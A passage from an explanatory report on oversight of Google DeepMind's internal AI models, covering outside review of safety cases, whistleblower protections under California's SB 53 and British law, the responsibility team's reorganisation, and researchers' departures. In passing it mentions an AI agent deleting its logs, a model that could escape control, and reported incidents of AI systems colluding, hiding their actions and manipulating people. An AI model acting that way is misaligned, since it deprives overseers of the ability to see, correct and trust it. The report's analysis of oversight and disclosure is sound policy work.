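- the weakest parts of the argument, and the changes that would make it invalid.

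If some of this has to stay secret, they want the developer to say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. This would supply much of what Google's clause on telling governments leaves out.

Speed would still be a problem. The review took three months, by which time Google's employees may have moved on to another model, and it came roughly a year after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. No outside group appears to have published a review of a Google safety case before Google released the model, or of one for a model it never released.

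### Whistleblowers in California

Employees can see an internal model without being invited, and SB 53 protects some of them if they report a danger. *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the protection covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The people who test Google's models for dangerous capabilities should qualify, but an engineer who happened to notice an agent deleting its logs might not, because dealing with such risks may not be part of their job.

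The act protects covered employees who report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. It covers reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they don't have to be right.

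The list doesn't include journalists, outside researchers or Cal OES. Leaving out Cal OES is odd because it receives Google's summaries, but anyone can report a critical safety incident through its portal.

Google can't use a contract or policy to prevent a protected report, and it can't retaliate against the person who makes one. It must also tell employees about their rights. An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court to stop it, and may have other remedies under existing law.

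A large developer must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. It must update the person who made the report each month on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This makes it harder for middle managers to hide a warning, and for directors to claim later that they never received it, but it doesn't inform anyone outside Google.

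California's older whistleblower law covers employees whom SB 53 leaves out. It protects any employee who reasonably believes their employer has broken the law and reports it to a government agency. The engineer with the deleted logs would therefore be protected when reporting a suspected violation of SB 53, but less so when reporting a danger that didn't involve breaking the law.

Employees' reports of violations may be more useful than their reports of danger. SB 53 requires Google to follow its own framework, so if Google let a model at the stealth level automate research without the promised review, an employee could report this without showing that a catastrophe was likely. But if Google had followed all its rules, an employee probably couldn't safely report that a model had reached a critical level.

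### Employees in London

Many of Google DeepMind's researchers work in London, where California's whistleblower protections probably don't cover them. SB 53 doesn't explicitly extend those protections abroad, and courts generally presume that California's employment laws don't protect people who work elsewhere. Someone who worked partly in California might have a better argument for coverage. Google's own duties as a developer still apply when it does the relevant work in London.

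British law protects a wider group, because the Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended by the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, covers workers in general, whether or not they work on safety. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that a report is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a risk to someone's health or safety. The legal obligation can come from another country's law, so a researcher in London could report that Google had violated SB 53 and be protected under British law.

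Finding the right person to tell is difficult. A worker can go fairly easily to the employer or a lawyer, or to an official on a government list of "prescribed persons" if that official's remit covers the subject. The list includes members of Parliament, but the AI Security Institute, the British body best able to understand the report, doesn't appear to be on it. A worker must meet stricter conditions to go to the press or California's Attorney General. For example, the worker may need to have raised the matter with Google first or have reason to fear that Google would conceal the evidence.

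In Britain, Google can't use a confidentiality agreement to prevent a protected report. If it dismisses someone for making one, the dismissal is automatically unfair, and the compensation has no upper limit. Unlike SB 53, the British legislation doesn't generally require a company to provide an anonymous internal channel.

The table applies the two sets of rules to invented cases. In each case, the Californian employee works on safety, both employees have good grounds for their beliefs, and each chooses a recipient the law allows.

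| What the employee knows | Protected under SB 53? | Protected in Britain? |
|---|---|---|
| Google skipped a review that its framework required | Yes, as a violation of the act | Probably, as a breach of a legal obligation |
| An internal model could escape control and kill many people | Yes, if the danger is specific and substantial | Probably, as a danger to health or safety |
| A model has reached the cyber critical level, and Google has followed its rules | Probably not | Probably not, unless it endangers someone |
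| Internal use has greatly accelerated AI research, and Google has followed its rules | Probably not | Probably not |
| Google has signed a lawful military contract that the employee considers immoral | No | Probably not |

The two rows about models at critical levels are the most worrying. An employee who told a government about either model might be helping the public, but could lose their job for it.

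### The responsibility team and the union

Legal protection for whistleblowers is useful only if they know about a danger, so it matters where Google puts its safety staff. Google plans to move Google DeepMind's 90-person responsibility team to the company's global affairs division. Critics fear that the team will lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats, according to *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, an article by the whistleblower support group Blueprint for Free Speech.

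In global affairs, the team could share what it knows with the people who talk to governments. But those people also have to protect Google's reputation and oppose rules the company dislikes.

For whistleblowing, the team's access to models probably matters more than who it reports to. SB 53 protects people based on their responsibilities, so changing departments shouldn't remove anyone's protection if their work stays the same. But if the team sees new checkpoints only when Google is preparing a release, its members will have nothing to report about a model that Google keeps internal. It is unclear from the coverage whether they will keep their access to such models.

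Some Google DeepMind staff in London have also been seeking union recognition, and Google's military work is a major grievance. A recognised union could advise an employee who is afraid to speak out and make retaliation more awkward for Google. But it would normally bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and recognition wouldn't entitle it to see a model's test results. It could still ask Google for stronger protections than the law provides, such as a promise that researchers may speak to the AI Security Institute.

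### What researchers have said

Several researchers have publicly criticised Google or the wider industry, and some of the most detailed complaints are about military contracts. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (July 2026), Alex Turner describes his failed attempt to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. He appealed to senior colleagues, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and wrote a framework of limits and oversight for government contracts, which he says nobody evaluated.

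Turner argues that powerful people and institutions abandoned their ethical promises under pressure. He says Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, insisted that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". He also says that Dean, who still worked at Google, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon.

This dispute is about who should use Google's AI and for what. It isn't evidence that an unreleased model has reached a critical level, but it does affect how much to rely on a voluntary commitment such as Google's clause on telling governments. If Turner is right, senior people can sincerely support a principle and still give way when a powerful customer pressures them.

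Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team in August 2026 and joined METR, after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He warned that AI could cause "immense harm" within five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026). IT之家 reported that he had enjoyed working at Google DeepMind but thought the risks had become too high. He worried about AI systems helping to build stronger successors before anyone knew how to do so safely, and cited recent incidents in which systems had colluded, hacked companies, hidden their actions and manipulated people.

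Engels presumably knew more about Google's internal models than almost anyone outside the company. But the reports of his statement don't mention a particular Google model or a finding that Google had kept secret, and his concern was about all the companies trying to build superintelligence. It would therefore be a mistake to read his resignation as a hint about something he saw at Google. He may have drawn a gloomier conclusion than his colleagues from much the same evidence.

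His new job at METR could do more for this channel than his warning. He will presumably have to keep Google's secrets, but he knows how the company tests its models and which questions its safety staff find hardest to answer. That knowledge would be useful if Google gave METR access again.
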